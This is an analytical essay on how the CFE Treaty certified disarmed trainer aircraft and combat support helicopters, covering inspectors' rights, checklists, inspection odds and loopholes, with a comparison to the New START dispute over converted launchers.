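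A hostile government could have waited until the thirtieth day to object, leaving the owner no time to respond, or objected to each batch in turn. It could also have offered to withdraw its objection in return for a concession on something else, such as access to a disputed site. An objection to a particular aircraft, say because its serial number did not match, would presumably have held up only that aircraft, but an objection to the disarming method would have covered the whole batch and could have been repeated for every later batch of that model.

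The deterrents to unfounded objections were mainly political. The objecting state had to notify everyone, so 28 other governments, some of them its allies, would have seen an unfounded complaint. It might also have invited complaints against its own certifications. NATO countries did not face this second risk over trainers, because they had chosen not to list any of theirs. The United States could have objected to a hundred MiG-23Us without putting any trainer certification of its own at risk. The risk was more evenly shared for helicopters, since both alliances had multi-purpose types.

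The veto had a sound purpose. The owner knew far more about the aircraft than anyone else, and only it could open another panel, remove another component or invite the inspectors back. An unresolved doubt counted against the owner, which gave it a reason to do these things. A deadline after which objections lapsed would have weakened that incentive, because the owner could have waited it out. The negotiators could have required the objecting state to give reasons, so that the owner at least knew what to fix.

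### The New START conversion dispute

New START, a later nuclear treaty, shows what can happen when an objection does not stop the count. The United States and Russia signed it in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2018). According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The ceiling of 800 was meant to prevent "breakout", in which a country keeps many empty launchers and loads them quickly after leaving the treaty.

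As in the CFE Treaty, a country could keep equipment but remove it from the count by converting it. A converted submarine tube had to be unable to launch a ballistic missile, and a converted bomber had to be unable to use nuclear weapons. The other side had to be able to confirm the results.

The United States used this option on a large scale. The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* reports that the Air Force modified 41 B-52H bombers so they could not deliver nuclear weapons, and that the Navy sealed 56 Trident II missile tubes, four on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. Reductions were due by February 5, 2018, and the Congressional Research Service wrote that both countries had met the goal.

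In a Foreign Ministry statement of February 27, 2018, reported by TASS in *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty are ironed out*, Russia accepted that the published American totals were within the New START limits. But it said the United States had met them partly by "unilaterally excluding" the 56 tubes and 41 bombers, which had been re-equipped in a way that Russia "cannot confirm" made them unfit for nuclear use. The ministry also complained that the United States had relabeled four "silo training launchers" as "training silos", a category that does not exist in the treaty. The disputed items totaled 101, more than 12 percent of the 800 allowed.

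The argument over the submarine tubes was about whether the change could be undone. The Navy had removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the covers shut, and both steps could be reversed. The United States answered that New START did not require conversions to be permanent, that removing the generators was one of the procedures it listed, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. Russia could reply that its right to confirm the result meant little if the United States alone decided when the result was good enough. Both positions have some basis in the text. The treaty provided for a demonstration when a conversion method was ambiguous, but it had no procedure for what should happen if the demonstration failed to convince the other side.

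The difficulty with the B-52H was closer to the one inspectors faced with a MiG trainer. A nuclear B-52H differs from a conventional one mainly in the equipment that connects the weapon to the aircraft, and confirming that small components are missing is harder than confirming that a tube has been sealed. The dispute over the four silos was simpler, because it was about definitions. The United States held that the silos were replicas that could not launch anything, and so were not launchers.

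In October 2018 Russia again said that it could not confirm American compliance, according to Fox News' *Russia challenges US compliance with nuclear arms treaty*. By January 2019 it had sent US lawmakers an unsigned letter. According to Military.com's *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019), the letter claimed that Russia had been unable to corroborate the conversion of the Trident launchers since 2015 and warned that the dispute could hurt talks on extending the treaty.

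None of this put the bombers or the tubes back into the count. At first, the doubt put Russia at a disadvantage. If its suspicions were justified, the United States had 97 launchers outside the ceiling that could be restored, and Russia could not use the treaty to make the United States count them. The extra launchers would not have permitted extra warheads, because the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads still applied, but they would have made breakout easier. The dispute later hurt the United States too, by giving Russia a standing grievance to raise in every discussion of the treaty's future.

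The two governments extended New START for five years in 2021 without settling the issue. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States responded by halting its own implementation of the verification provisions. That December the Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, still listed the American conversions among the matters that Russia could pursue if both sides returned to full implementation. Neither did. In January 2025 the State Department (2025) reported that Russia's failure to send notices had deprived the United States of a principal means of learning about Russian conversions and eliminations, and that it could not certify Russia's compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving the question of the 56 tubes unresolved.

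Under the CFE rule, a Russian objection within 30 days of each completion report would have kept the tubes and bombers in the American total. To get below 800, the United States would have had to retire other launchers or convert the disputed ones more drastically, for instance by shortening the tubes so that a Trident no longer fitted. It would have had a strong reason to look for a method that Russia would accept before its crews converted the tubes on 14 submarines.

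Russia, on the other hand, would have had little reason to accept anything. Relations were already poor in 2015, and an objection that needed no evidence and never expired would have let it tie up almost an eighth of the permitted American launchers without giving up anything in return. Its complaint that the work was reversible shows how easily this could have happened. The CFE protocols did not require disarming to be irreversible either, so a state could have made the same complaint about any MiG-21U whose launch rails were in storage. The owner could have correctly replied that it had removed every component on the list, but its aircraft would still have counted until the other side withdrew the objection.

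## What inspectors could see, open and test at the certification site

A government could object to a certification without sending inspectors, but a certification inspection was its best chance to gather evidence before the 30-day objection period ended. Its inspectors had only two days. They could climb into the aircraft and have the escorts open it up, but they could not insist on a test of anything they found.

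### The team and its two days

The *Protocol on Inspection* allowed a team of up to nine inspectors to divide into as many as three sub-teams. The owner could not refuse the visit, and no quota applied, but the owner did not have to admit more than one team at a time.

The nine inspectors' backgrounds probably mattered as much as their number. Each State Party could list up to 400 inspectors, and the protocol set no technical qualifications for them. An inspector on any accepted list could join any country's team, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, republished by the Federation of American Scientists. An American team could therefore have borrowed a technician from a country that flew the MiG-21. Someone who had serviced the aircraft would have recognized an empty bracket much faster than an infantry officer with a photograph of one.

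Two rules could keep a team from splitting into three sub-teams. Each sub-team had to be able to talk freely with the escorts in a language the owner had chosen from English, French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish, so a team with only two good Russian speakers might have been limited to two sub-teams. And when several teams were inspecting in the same country at once (in the Soviet Union, in the same military district), only one of them could split three ways. A routine inspection of a distant tank regiment could thus have reduced the working capacity of the team at the certification site by a third.

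The escorts examined the team's equipment at the border or airport and drove the inspectors to the site by a route the owner chose. The owner also paid for meals and lodging. In routine inspections the owner normally had nine hours to get the team to the site, but certification had no such limit. A slow journey did not shorten the inspection, because the two days covered only time at the site.

Delays at the site were more serious because they used up the inspectors' two days. In a challenge inspection, time that the escorts spent holding up access did not count against the team's allowance, but the certification rules had no equivalent. If a mechanic was slow to remove a panel, the inspectors could stay longer only if the owner agreed. Their government could still object afterward, which gave the owner a reason to have enough mechanics on hand.

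### What inspectors could carry

Inspectors had a right to bring binoculars, portable passive night vision devices, video and still cameras, dictaphones, tape measures, flashlights, magnetic compasses and laptops. They could also bring whatever documents they needed, which would have included the owner's block diagram, removal list and photographs. Much of the equipment suited a routine inspection of a large base, where a team might have to find its way around and count vehicles after dark. In a cockpit, the flashlight and the owner's photographs would have been the most useful.

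The list did not include X-ray equipment, hand tools, an electrical meter, which could have shown whether a wire still connected two points, or a borescope, a thin probe for looking into closed spaces. Inspectors could ask to bring such things, but the escorts could refuse an unlisted item for any reason, as the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains. To refuse a listed item such as binoculars, the escorts had to establish that it could do something ordinary binoculars could not. They could impound a rejected item at the border, and the inspectors had to take it home when they left.

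Certification was therefore a visual inspection, both in the rules and in practice. Inspectors could see that a cable had been cut but could not check whether an uncut cable was live.

### What the owner had to open

Inspectors could enter the aircraft or helicopter, look over the cockpit and interior, and check the manufacturer's serial number against the owner's announcement. They could also have the escorts remove access panels. The owner could not refuse any of this. The certification rules do not mention the outside of the aircraft, presumably because nobody expected a dispute over inspecting it.

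Inspectors could demand that panels be removed only where the owner had taken out components or wiring. They could ask the escorts to open a compartment that was not on the owner's removal list, but the escorts could refuse. The owner wrote that list and so largely decided which panels inspectors could demand to have opened.

Read literally, the rule did not let inspectors insist on opening any panel on a trainer that had never carried weapons, because the owner had removed nothing from it. The negotiators are very unlikely to have intended this, since they required the owner to send the diagram and photographs for an armed version of the same type. Those would have been of little use if inspectors could not look in the corresponding places. An owner that relied on the literal wording would have risked an objection, but one more phrase in the protocol would have made the inspectors' right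 clear.

### Why the owner could refuse to switch anything on

For helicopters only, inspectors could ask to watch the activation of any weapon system component. The owner could refuse.

The restriction to helicopters makes sense because a certified trainer should have had no weapon components left to activate. A converted Mi-8, however, could keep its guns and rockets, along with their panels and wiring. An inspector might not have been able to tell just by looking at the switches which weapons they controlled, but could have found out by watching them work.

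Neither the treaty nor the American commentary explains why the owner could refuse. One likely reason is secrecy. A foreign officer learns very little from an empty bracket, especially if he already has a photograph of it. A working sight or gun control reveals how a weapon performs, and in this case the owner was entitled to keep the weapon, which the treaty did not limit. Safety may have been another reason, since switching on firing circuits in a hangar full of people is risky and the owner was responsible for the inspectors' safety.

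A demonstration could also have confirmed that a component worked, but a failure to respond would not have proved that the owner had removed anything. Suppose inspectors suspected that one position on a weapon selector had once selected missiles. If the escorts turned the selector to that position and a rocket pod responded, the inspectors would have had an innocent explanation for the switch. If nothing responded, the owner might have removed the missile circuit, or somebody might only have pulled a circuit breaker before the inspection.

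If the owner refused a request, inspectors could record the refusal and the question that had prompted it, and their government could then hold up the certification. An owner with nothing to hide would often have found it easier to turn on the power for five minutes than to refuse.

### Whether the owner could cover things up

The treaty text published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office gave the host a general right to shroud "individual sensitive items of equipment", and the host's escorts could deny access to anything shrouded. If this right applied at certification sites, it could have undermined the inspectors' right to look around the interior.

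The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* is inconsistent about whether owners could shroud items during certification inspections. It first describes the whole group of access rules that includes shrouding as applying only to routine and challenge inspections. Several paragraphs later, it concludes that owners could shroud items during certification inspections too, as long as this did not conflict with other provisions of the treaty. The second statement is more careful because it rests on the wording of the shrouding rule, which, unlike several neighboring rules, does not mention any particular type of inspection.

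On that reading, the owner could not have covered the serial number or a place where it had removed a component, because inspectors had a right to see both. It could probably have put a cloth over a coding device for the radio. The commentary also stresses the word "individual", so covering the whole instrument panel would not have been allowed.

The rules were hard to apply to an aiming unit that the owner had left in a trainer because it was integral to navigation. The owner might have considered the unit sensitive, and it was the part of the cockpit inspectors would most have wanted to see. Their right to inspect the cockpit visually suggests that the owner had to show it, but the text does not specify how much of the cockpit the owner could cover before violating that right. For shrouded objects, escorts normally had to declare whether there was a tank, an aircraft or another listed item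 underneath. That declaration was useful in a warehouse, but it would not help inspectors identify a covered box the size of a toaster.

### A checklist for one MiG-21U

The checklist below is illustrative, because the treaty contains none. It pairs each item the owner had to remove or disable with the place where inspectors would have looked for it. Inspectors would have taken the exact positions from the owner's photographs.

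| Item | Where inspectors look | What would raise a doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the aircraft | Manufacturer's serial number | The number is missing, altered or not in the announcement |
| Launchers and removable weapon mounts | Undersides of the wings and fuselage | A rail or adapter is still attached |
| Built-in hardpoints | The fittings at each reinforced point | A fitting looks able to take a launcher |
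| Weapon selection, arming and firing controls | Both cockpits, including the control sticks | A switch remains, or a blank plate hides a connector |
| Firing units outside the cockpits | Equipment bays, with panels off | A box remains on a mounting that should be empty |
| Aiming and guidance units | Instrument panels and equipment bays | A unit remains, but the diagram shows no link to navigation or flight controls |
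| Electronic warfare and reconnaissance equipment | Cockpits, bays and places where antennas were mounted | An antenna or control panel remains |
| Wiring for all of these systems | Behind the opened panels | A cable has no gap where the owner reported cutting it |

In a sub-team of three, one inspector could have worked in the cockpits with the photographs while another directed the removal of panels and the third recorded what they found. Inspectors needed to check both of the trainer's cockpits, because the instructor's might have had its own weapon controls.

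The wiring would have been the hardest item to check. The owner's diagram did not have to show where the cables ran, so an inspector could not have used it to tell which wires in a bundle behind a panel had once led to a launcher. The practical approach would have been to ask the escorts to point out each cut and then check for a gap.

### A checklist for one Mi-8

On an Mi-8, the owner had to remove only what served guided weapons, so this checklist also has to cover weapons that could stay.

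| Item | Where inspectors look | What would raise a doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the helicopter | Serial number stamped in a main structural member | The stamp is missing, altered or not in the announcement |
| Guided missile launchers and fittings | Weapon supports and fuselage sides | A missile rail or bracket remains |
| Supports that can carry several kinds of weapon | Parts that served only guided weapons | A missile latch or connector still looks usable |
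| Fire control system for guided weapons | Cockpit, cabin and equipment bays | A panel or steering control for missiles remains |
| Aiming system for guided weapons | The position of the sight shown in the photographs | The sight or part of it remains |
| Wiring for both systems | Behind the opened panels | Any of this wiring remains, even if the owner has cut it |
| Guns, rockets and their controls, which may stay | Cockpit and weapon supports | The owner cannot link a control to a permitted weapon |

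Cut wires could have been acceptable in a MiG-21U, but in the Mi-8 they would have been a violation if they had belonged to the missile system.

The last row would probably have caused the most argument, because inspectors had no diagram of the gun and rocket controls. They could match a suspicious box with a prohibited component, but if it matched none, they had to rely on the escorts' explanation of it. A request for activation would also have been most useful here.

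### What a visual check could not settle

A component's absence was hard to fake, because inspectors could see that the mounting for a firing unit was empty without relying on the owner's records. An owner that wanted to keep a weapon capability would have had to put a substitute elsewhere in the aircraft or restore the capability after the inspectors left.

Waiting until the inspection was over would have been easier, because the owner could keep the parts it had removed and take more from destroyed aircraft. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* required it to present only the fuselage of a combat aircraft for destruction, and let it keep and use parts that the rules did not require it to destroy. A country scrapping armed MiG-21s could therefore have stored the launch rails from their wings without breaking any rule, and inspectors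 at a certification site could not have asked to see them.

An inspector with the right background could have guessed how long it would take to put the removed equipment back. Replacing a missing panel with intact connectors behind it might take an afternoon, while rewiring a cockpit stripped of its weapon wiring might take weeks. This estimate would have been one of the most useful things for other governments to know, but it did not affect whether the aircraft qualified, because the rules set no minimum repair time. Intact connectors could still have been a problem, because the owner had to disable the weapon circuits.

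The inspection also showed the aircraft only as it was that day, so inspectors had the right to repeat the internal inspection later, when the aircraft was in service with its unit.

### How many aircraft a team could examine

The treaty does not indicate how long it should take to inspect one aircraft. As an illustration, suppose that each sub-team needs two hours per airframe and that two days provide 16 working hours. Each sub-team can then inspect eight aircraft, and three sub-teams can inspect 24. The answer changes considerably with the assumptions:

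| Assumptions | Airframes in one visit |
|---|---|
| Three sub-teams, 16 hours, two hours each | 24 |
| Same, with three hours set aside for the report | 18 |
| Two sub-teams, 16 hours, two hours each | 16 |
| Three sub-teams, 16 hours, four hours each | 12 |

The second row is more realistic than the first, because the team had to finish its report before leaving the site. The two hours per airframe depend mainly on how quickly the escorts opened and closed the panels. The owner could have saved time by removing the panels from every aircraft beforehand.

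Inspecting all 550 trainers that one State Party was allowed to reclassify would have taken other states 23 visits at 24 aircraft per visit, or 31 visits at 18. With full teams, the 23 visits would have required 414 inspector-days at the sites. Spread over the 40 months in which reclassification was possible, they would have meant one visit every seven or eight weeks. A group of allied governments sharing the work could have managed either number, although NATO members were also sending teams to watch the destruction of tanks and aircraft during the same months.

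The owner chose the batch size. If it had offered 60 MiG-21Us at once, a team that could inspect 24 would have left 36 uninspected. Suppose the team had chosen its 24 at random from the serial numbers in the announcement, and that it never missed a prohibited component in an aircraft it inspected. If one of the 60 still had such a component, the team would have had a 40 percent chance of finding it. If five did, the team would have had about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one.

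Inspecting a sample would therefore probably have caught an owner that was cheating on a useful scale, though it could easily have missed a single badly disarmed aircraft. Finding one bad aircraft would have been enough, because the inspecting government could then have objected to the whole batch. However, the protocol does not expressly let inspectors choose the order in which they examine the aircraft, and an owner could have tried to steer them toward the properly disarmed ones.

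### The comparison with inspections of destruction

Inspectors who came to watch an owner destroy its weapons had much more freedom. The owner announced a period of 30 to 90 days for the work, and under the *Protocol on Inspection* the team could arrive and leave at any time during that period and for three days afterward. The team could also stay for the whole period and watch every cut.

Inspectors could record the serial number of a tank or aircraft before its destruction, or add their own mark, and look for the number or mark on the remains. This prevented an owner from showing them an intact aircraft and later presenting an older wreck as the same one. The owner also had to keep a register at the site with each item's serial number and the dates work on it started and finished. It had to keep the remains available for at least three days after the period ended, unless inspectors finished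 with them sooner.

Inspectors certifying a MiG-21U had not seen that particular aircraft with its weapon panels installed, although a colleague might have seen it on an earlier visit to its regiment. They relied on photographs of another aircraft of the same model. There was no register of the disarming work, and inspectors had no right to mark the aircraft.

If inspectors had put a numbered seal on a closed panel, a later team could have seen whether anyone had opened it. The negotiators knew about marking, since they provided for it in the next section of the protocol. They may have left it out here because certified aircraft went back into service, and mechanics would have had reason to open the same panels for routine maintenance. Seals would then have caused many false alarms or required many notices to explain broken seals.

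Other states thus had the closest view of the changes that were hardest to reverse, such as sawing a fuselage into three pieces. Certification partly made up for the more limited view of easily reversed changes by giving inspectors access to the aircraft's interior, which they did not need when an aircraft had been sawn up.

### The report and the final hour

Before leaving the site, the inspectors had to give the escorts a written report. The escorts had one hour to add any comments and countersign it, unless the two teams agreed on an extension. The escort team leader's signature acknowledged receipt, so an owner could sign a report it disputed and state its objections in the comments. The short deadline kept the escorts from delaying an unwelcome report while they waited for instructions from the capital.

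The report had to be factual and follow a standard format agreed in the Joint Consultative Group. For a certification, the protocol required it to include the site, the dates of the team's visit, the number and models of aircraft observed, and any serial numbers recorded. The protocol did not require inspectors to list the panels they had opened or the components they had looked for, or to state a conclusion. Unless the agreed format required more, a government reading a report with no adverse remarks would have known that a foreign team had seen twenty particular MiG-23Us, but not how thoroughly the team had examined them.

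If inspectors found something they could not explain, such as a connector behind a panel where there should have been nothing, they could ask the escorts to clarify it, and the escorts had to answer promptly. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* notes that the treaty set no standard for what counted as a clarification, and that it required far less than proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". Inspectors could also take measurements, which one member of each team had to confirm on the spot. Measuring the distance between two lugs, for example, might have helped to show what a hardpoint could carry.

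If the escorts' answer did not satisfy the inspectors, they could photograph the item with an instant camera. The question, the escorts' explanation and any relevant photographs then went into the report. Instant prints let both teams see the photographs before anyone signed the report, which was not possible with ordinary film in 1990.

These photographs were an exception to the general rule that inspectors needed the escorts' approval to take pictures inside a building, which would have included most hangars. The escorts could not refuse approval when inspectors wanted to document an unresolved doubt, unless they had designated the object as a "sensitive point". The owner might therefore have let inspectors look at a retained aiming unit but forbidden them to photograph it, so the experts at home would have had only a written description.

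The treaty uses "ambiguity" for both a question recorded in an inspection report and a formal objection to a certification. If a question was recorded but no government formally objected, the aircraft still left the count with the question unresolved. Either side could forward the report to other governments, and reports normally went to the Joint Consultative Group as well. So even if the inspecting state kept quiet for diplomatic reasons, a state that had sent nobody to the site could have used the photograph to object.

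## Later checks that certified items stayed disarmed

After a certified trainer or helicopter returned to an ordinary unit, its owner still had to report it, and inspectors could open it again on later visits. Unlike the first inspection, those visits counted against a limited yearly allowance, and inspectors may not have been able to visit some units.

### What owners still had to declare

The treaty distinguished equipment "limited by" it, which counted toward the ceilings, from equipment that was only "subject to" it. Certified trainers and combat support helicopters were only "subject to" the treaty, but their owners still had to report them to the other States Parties, unit by unit, with the rest of their forces. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* makes clear that this requirement covered even units with no limited equipment.

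The yearly data gave counts for each unit, while the serial numbers were in the owner's earlier reports that a certification was complete. A government that had kept those reports in order could look up any certified MiG-21U its inspectors found and see when the owner had certified it and where it had first gone.

Later moves were harder to follow. Between the yearly exchanges, owners had to announce changes of 10 percent or more in a unit's treaty-limited equipment, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Condition (5) (C) Report* (2011), a compliance report that the Senate requires every year. Certified trainers were no longer treaty-limited, so an owner could apparently move a whole squadron of them in February without the other governments learning of it until the next yearly exchange.

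### Which aircraft inspectors could open again

Inspectors on a routine or challenge inspection could normally examine equipment only closely enough to confirm its number and type. Paragraphs 30 and 31 of Section VI of the *Protocol on Inspection* made an exception for certified aircraft. If the escort team declared that a trainer on the list of seven had been certified as unarmed, inspectors could inspect its interior, with the same rights as at the certification site to enter the cockpit, check the serial number and have panels removed. For helicopters, they could also ask to see a weapon component switched on, and the owner could again refuse.

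The helicopter rule was broader. It applied to any helicopter that the escorts declared to be a combat support helicopter, if its type "is or has been" on the list of multi-purpose attack helicopters. It therefore covered helicopters that had never gone through certification because their owners had declared them as combat support from the start. Because of the words "has been", States Parties also could not end the checks by removing a type from the list.

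For helicopters declared as combat support from the start, a later visit was the only internal check the treaty provided. Inspectors had no certification report with serial numbers. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters*, a country that held only combat support versions of a type, and converted none, did not have to send diagrams or photographs either. Read literally, the rules let inspectors look around the cabin for a missile sight but not insist on seeing behind a panel, because the owner had removed nothing under the treaty.

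Finding a problem at the unit also had weaker consequences than finding one at the certification site, because the aircraft had already left the count and an objection could no longer keep it in. The inspectors' government had to raise the matter in the Joint Consultative Group, where the state that owned the aircraft could block a decision.

A rearmed Mi-8 counted again by definition in a country that had both attack and combat support versions of the type. The trainer rules had no equally plain provision. Few governments would have accepted that a MiG-23U with its firing units back in place was still an unarmed trainer, but the treaty had no procedure for reversing a certification.

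Routine inspection reports also required less detail. After a certification, inspectors had to list any serial numbers they had recorded, but after a routine inspection they had to report only how many aircraft they had seen and of what type. If two teams visited the same regiment three years apart, their reports might not have shown whether they had looked at the same aircraft.

### The 100 reconnaissance Mi-24s

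The treaty exempted 100 Soviet Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters, equipped for reconnaissance, spotting or sampling, from its ceilings without requiring their weapons to be removed. Their owner had to report them, and paragraph 30 made them subject to internal inspection.

Inspectors checked that a converted Mi-8 had no missile equipment. The exception for the Mi-24R did not require the owner to remove anything, so inspectors could check only that it had reconnaissance or sampling gear. Finding this gear would have confirmed that the helicopter had another role, but not that it was unable to attack. Here too, inspectors could not insist on opening panels.

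The main safeguard was a combined limit of 100 Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters, five percent of the 2,000 attack helicopters allowed to each group of states. Any above that limit counted as attack helicopters, however they were equipped. An inspection team at one airfield could not check the total, because that required adding up declarations from the whole region. After the Soviet Union broke up, eight countries shared the limit.

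### How much warning the owner had

An owner that had secretly rearmed its trainers would have wanted time to hide the evidence before a routine inspection. It had 36 hours' notice that a team was coming, but the inspectors did not name the first site until one to 16 hours after they arrived in the country. The owner could then take up to six hours to prepare the site, and a briefing of up to an hour came before the inspection. An owner that used all the time allowed therefore had at least about 44 hours between notice and inspection, but only the last seven or so came after it knew which base to prepare.

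Seven hours might have been enough to pull a few boxes out of one or two aircraft, but hardly enough to strip new wiring out of a dozen. Flying the aircraft elsewhere would have been much easier.

If a unit had fewer combat aircraft or combat helicopters than its owner had reported, the briefing had to give the temporary location of the missing ones. If more than 15 percent of the reported number were missing, the inspectors could go to that location next. Neither rule included reclassified trainers in its list of covered equipment. Under the letter of the rules, escorts at a base that had reported ten certified MiG-21Us could have shown the team four without explaining where the others were. The inspectors would have noticed and would probably have recorded the shortfall, but they had no special right to follow the other six. Both rules did cover converted helicopters, which fell under "combat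 helicopters".

Shelters were less of a problem. Inspectors could look into a hardened aircraft shelter from outside but needed approval to enter. If the escorts refused, they had to bring the aircraft out on request.

Routine inspections also left little time to examine trainers. The team had up to 48 hours at the site, the same as in a certification inspection, but it had to count everything else the unit held as well. It would probably have opened two or three trainers and only counted the rest.

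### The odds of a visit

Certification inspections had no quota, but an internal inspection at a unit could take place only during a routine or challenge inspection, and the treaty rationed both. The ration depended on the period and on how many objects of verification the country had:

| Period | Routine inspections a State Party had to accept |
|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20 percent of its objects of verification |
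| Three years of reductions | 10 percent a year |
| Next 120 days | 20 percent |
| Afterward, without end | 15 percent a year |

The rate was lowest during the three years when owners were disarming trainers. The American analysis explains that States Parties could watch reductions without any quota during those years. But those extra visits were to reduction and certification sites, so they did not show whether a trainer certified in the first year was still disarmed in its regiment in the third. A unit that received its certified trainers at the start of the three years had about a 42 percent chance of a visit by the end of the second 120-day period, if inspectors chose it no more often than any other unit.

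At the permanent rate of 15 percent a year, a randomly chosen object of verification had an 85 percent chance of going uninspected in any one year. Its chance of going uninspected for five years in a row was 0.85^5, or about 44 percent, so its chance of at least one inspection in five years was about 56 percent.

This estimate is somewhat high because challenge inspections came out of the same allowance. They could use up to 23 percent of it, which would have cut the yearly rate for objects of verification to about 11.6 percent. The last column of the next table uses the higher quota from a revision of the treaty agreed in 1999.

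| Years | Chance of at least one visit at 15 percent | With the maximum number of challenge inspections | At 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 percent | 12 percent | 20 percent |
| 2 | 28 percent | 22 percent | 36 percent |
| 3 | 39 percent | 31 percent | 49 percent |
| 5 | 56 percent | 46 percent | 67 percent |
| 10 | 80 percent | 71 percent | 89 percent |

These figures assume that inspectors use the whole quota each year and choose sites without preferences or regard to earlier visits. Inspectors who avoided repeats would have reached 75 percent of a country's objects of verification in five years and the rest before the end of the seventh. But a country that noticed this pattern would have known that a regiment would not be inspected again for several years after each visit.

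Inspectors preferred some sites to others. Suppose a country has 100 objects of verification and must accept 15 routine inspections a year, and ten of the 100 hold certified aircraft. If other governments send five of the 15 inspections to those ten units, each has a 50 percent chance of a visit every year and about a 97 percent chance over five years. The other 90 units share the remaining ten inspections, so each one's five-year chance falls from 56 to about 45 percent. Most governments worried mainly about tank regiments, so many would have hesitated to make that trade for a few dozen old trainers.

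A State Party did not have to accept more than half of its yearly inspection quota from any one country. The members of each group also divided their inspections among themselves, so a government that wanted MiG-23Us checked had to use its own share or persuade its allies to use theirs.

Random selection works better against cheating on a larger scale. If the same country rearmed its trainers at five of its 100 objects of verification, 15 random inspections a year would have about a 56 percent chance of reaching at least one of the five within one year, and about a 98 percent chance within five years. The team would still have had to open the right aircraft and recognize what it saw. But an owner that wanted a useful reserve of armed jets would have had to rearm many of them and keep them armed for years, and its chance of escaping a visit would have shrunk every year.

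### Units that held only certified aircraft

All of this assumes that the unit was an object of verification, because routine inspections went only to those. The definition may have excluded units that held only certified aircraft.

A regiment, wing or squadron qualified if it held equipment "limited by the Treaty". A training regiment whose only aircraft were certified MiG-21Us held none. According to the American analysis, units did not qualify if their only equipment was subject to the treaty but not limited by it. Its example is a unit of armored vehicles that resemble troop carriers, but the same reasoning applies to certified trainers and converted helicopters.

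Airfields offered a possible way around this. A military airfield could itself be an object of verification, and the protocol defined one as a permanent military complex from which at least six combat aircraft or helicopters "limited by the Treaty or subject to internal inspection" routinely operated. According to the American analysis, "subject to internal inspection" refers to certified trainers and helicopters. Six certified MiG-21Us were therefore enough to make a base a military airfield.

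Certified aircraft alone did not make a base an object of verification, because the protocol also required treaty-limited equipment to be permanently or routinely present. The American analysis repeats this condition. The mention of internal inspection therefore seems to matter only at bases that had both. A base with five certified trainers and one armed fighter, all flying regularly, would have met both conditions, but it would have stopped being an object of verification if the fighter left for good. Perhaps the drafters meant to cover bases with only certified aircraft and failed to carry the phrase over into the other definition. The text alone does not settle this, but read literally, it leaves those bases out.

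Many units share a base, which narrowed this gap. An inspection of one object of verification gave access to the entire site except areas belonging exclusively to another object of verification. Inspectors could therefore reach certified trainers parked at the far end of a fighter base, since the trainers' unit was not an object of verification and had no protected area of its own. Only bases without any treaty-limited equipment lay outside the routine inspections. A country could have such a base, for example a flying school, without intending to cheat.

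At such a base, other governments could use only the challenge inspection. Paragraphs 30 and 31 applied there too, but the host could turn the team away within two hours if it gave reasonable assurance that the area held no treaty-limited equipment. For certified trainers this was circular, because the truth of the assurance depended on whether they were still disarmed, which the inspectors had come to check. A refusal did not count against the quota, so the team could go elsewhere, but its government would have learned only that the host had refused the inspection.

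The same limit applied to units outside a country's land, air and air defense forces, such as naval infantry, an example from the American analysis. Even armed equipment in these units, though it counted toward the ceilings, did not make them objects of verification, so inspectors could reach them only through a challenge inspection.

An owner that wanted to exploit the gap could have gathered its certified trainers at one remote field. It would have had to report the field in its yearly data, and satellites could have watched for weapons under the wings. But the owner could have refitted the firing controls and wiring inside the aircraft at its own pace. The negotiators could have closed the gap by adding the words "or subject to internal inspection" to the definition of an object of verification.

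### What the 1999 revision would have changed

The States Parties signed a revised version of the treaty, the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (OSCE, 1999), in Istanbul in November 1999. The agreement, which never entered into force, would have left certification almost unchanged. It would have kept the seven trainer models, the limits of 550 trainers and 130 MiG-25Us, the 30-day objection period and the open-ended effect of an objection.

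So did the deadline for trainers, which was 40 months after the entry into force of "the Treaty", meaning the 1990 treaty. That deadline had passed before the parties signed the revision. On the plain wording, the trainer procedure would have survived with no aircraft left to use it on, and in practice would have affected only trainers that were already certified. Helicopter conversions had no such deadline and could have continued.

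The revision would have made only one real change to certification itself, a small one. The 1990 rules let only members of the same group share a certification site. Because the revision abolished the groups, it would have let any States Parties share one.

Later checks would have changed more:

| | 1990 treaty | 1999 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent yearly quota | 15 percent of objects of verification | 20 percent |
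| Extra inspections | None required | Up to 10 a year in Russia and one in Ukraine, in specified regions, at the inspectors' expense |
| Mi-24R and Mi-24K allowance | 100 for the Soviet Union | The same 100, divided among eight successor states |
| Notice to all States Parties after a routine inspection | None required | Within 72 hours, with the sites and units inspected and the quota remaining |

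Russia's share of the Mi-24 allowance was 50, Ukraine's 18 and Belarus's 16. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova would have had four each and Kazakhstan none. Dividing the allowance this way would have made the number easier to check, because each country would have been responsible for its own share.

The higher quota would have raised the five-year chance of a visit from 56 to 67 percent. The revision also created inspections of much larger areas, up to 10,000 square kilometers, when a country exceeded its territorial ceiling. But the right to open certified aircraft still applied only during routine and challenge inspections. The revision kept the old definition of a military airfield, and the rule on following absent aircraft still did not mention reclassified trainers.

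### What the public record shows

No government appears to have published how many aircraft and helicopters were certified under the treaty, or how many certification inspections and later internal inspections took place. Governments could have counted the certified aircraft and helicopters by adding up the owners' completion reports. Inspection results were more restricted, because the *Protocol on Inspection* barred public disclosure of information from an inspection without the inspecting state's express consent.

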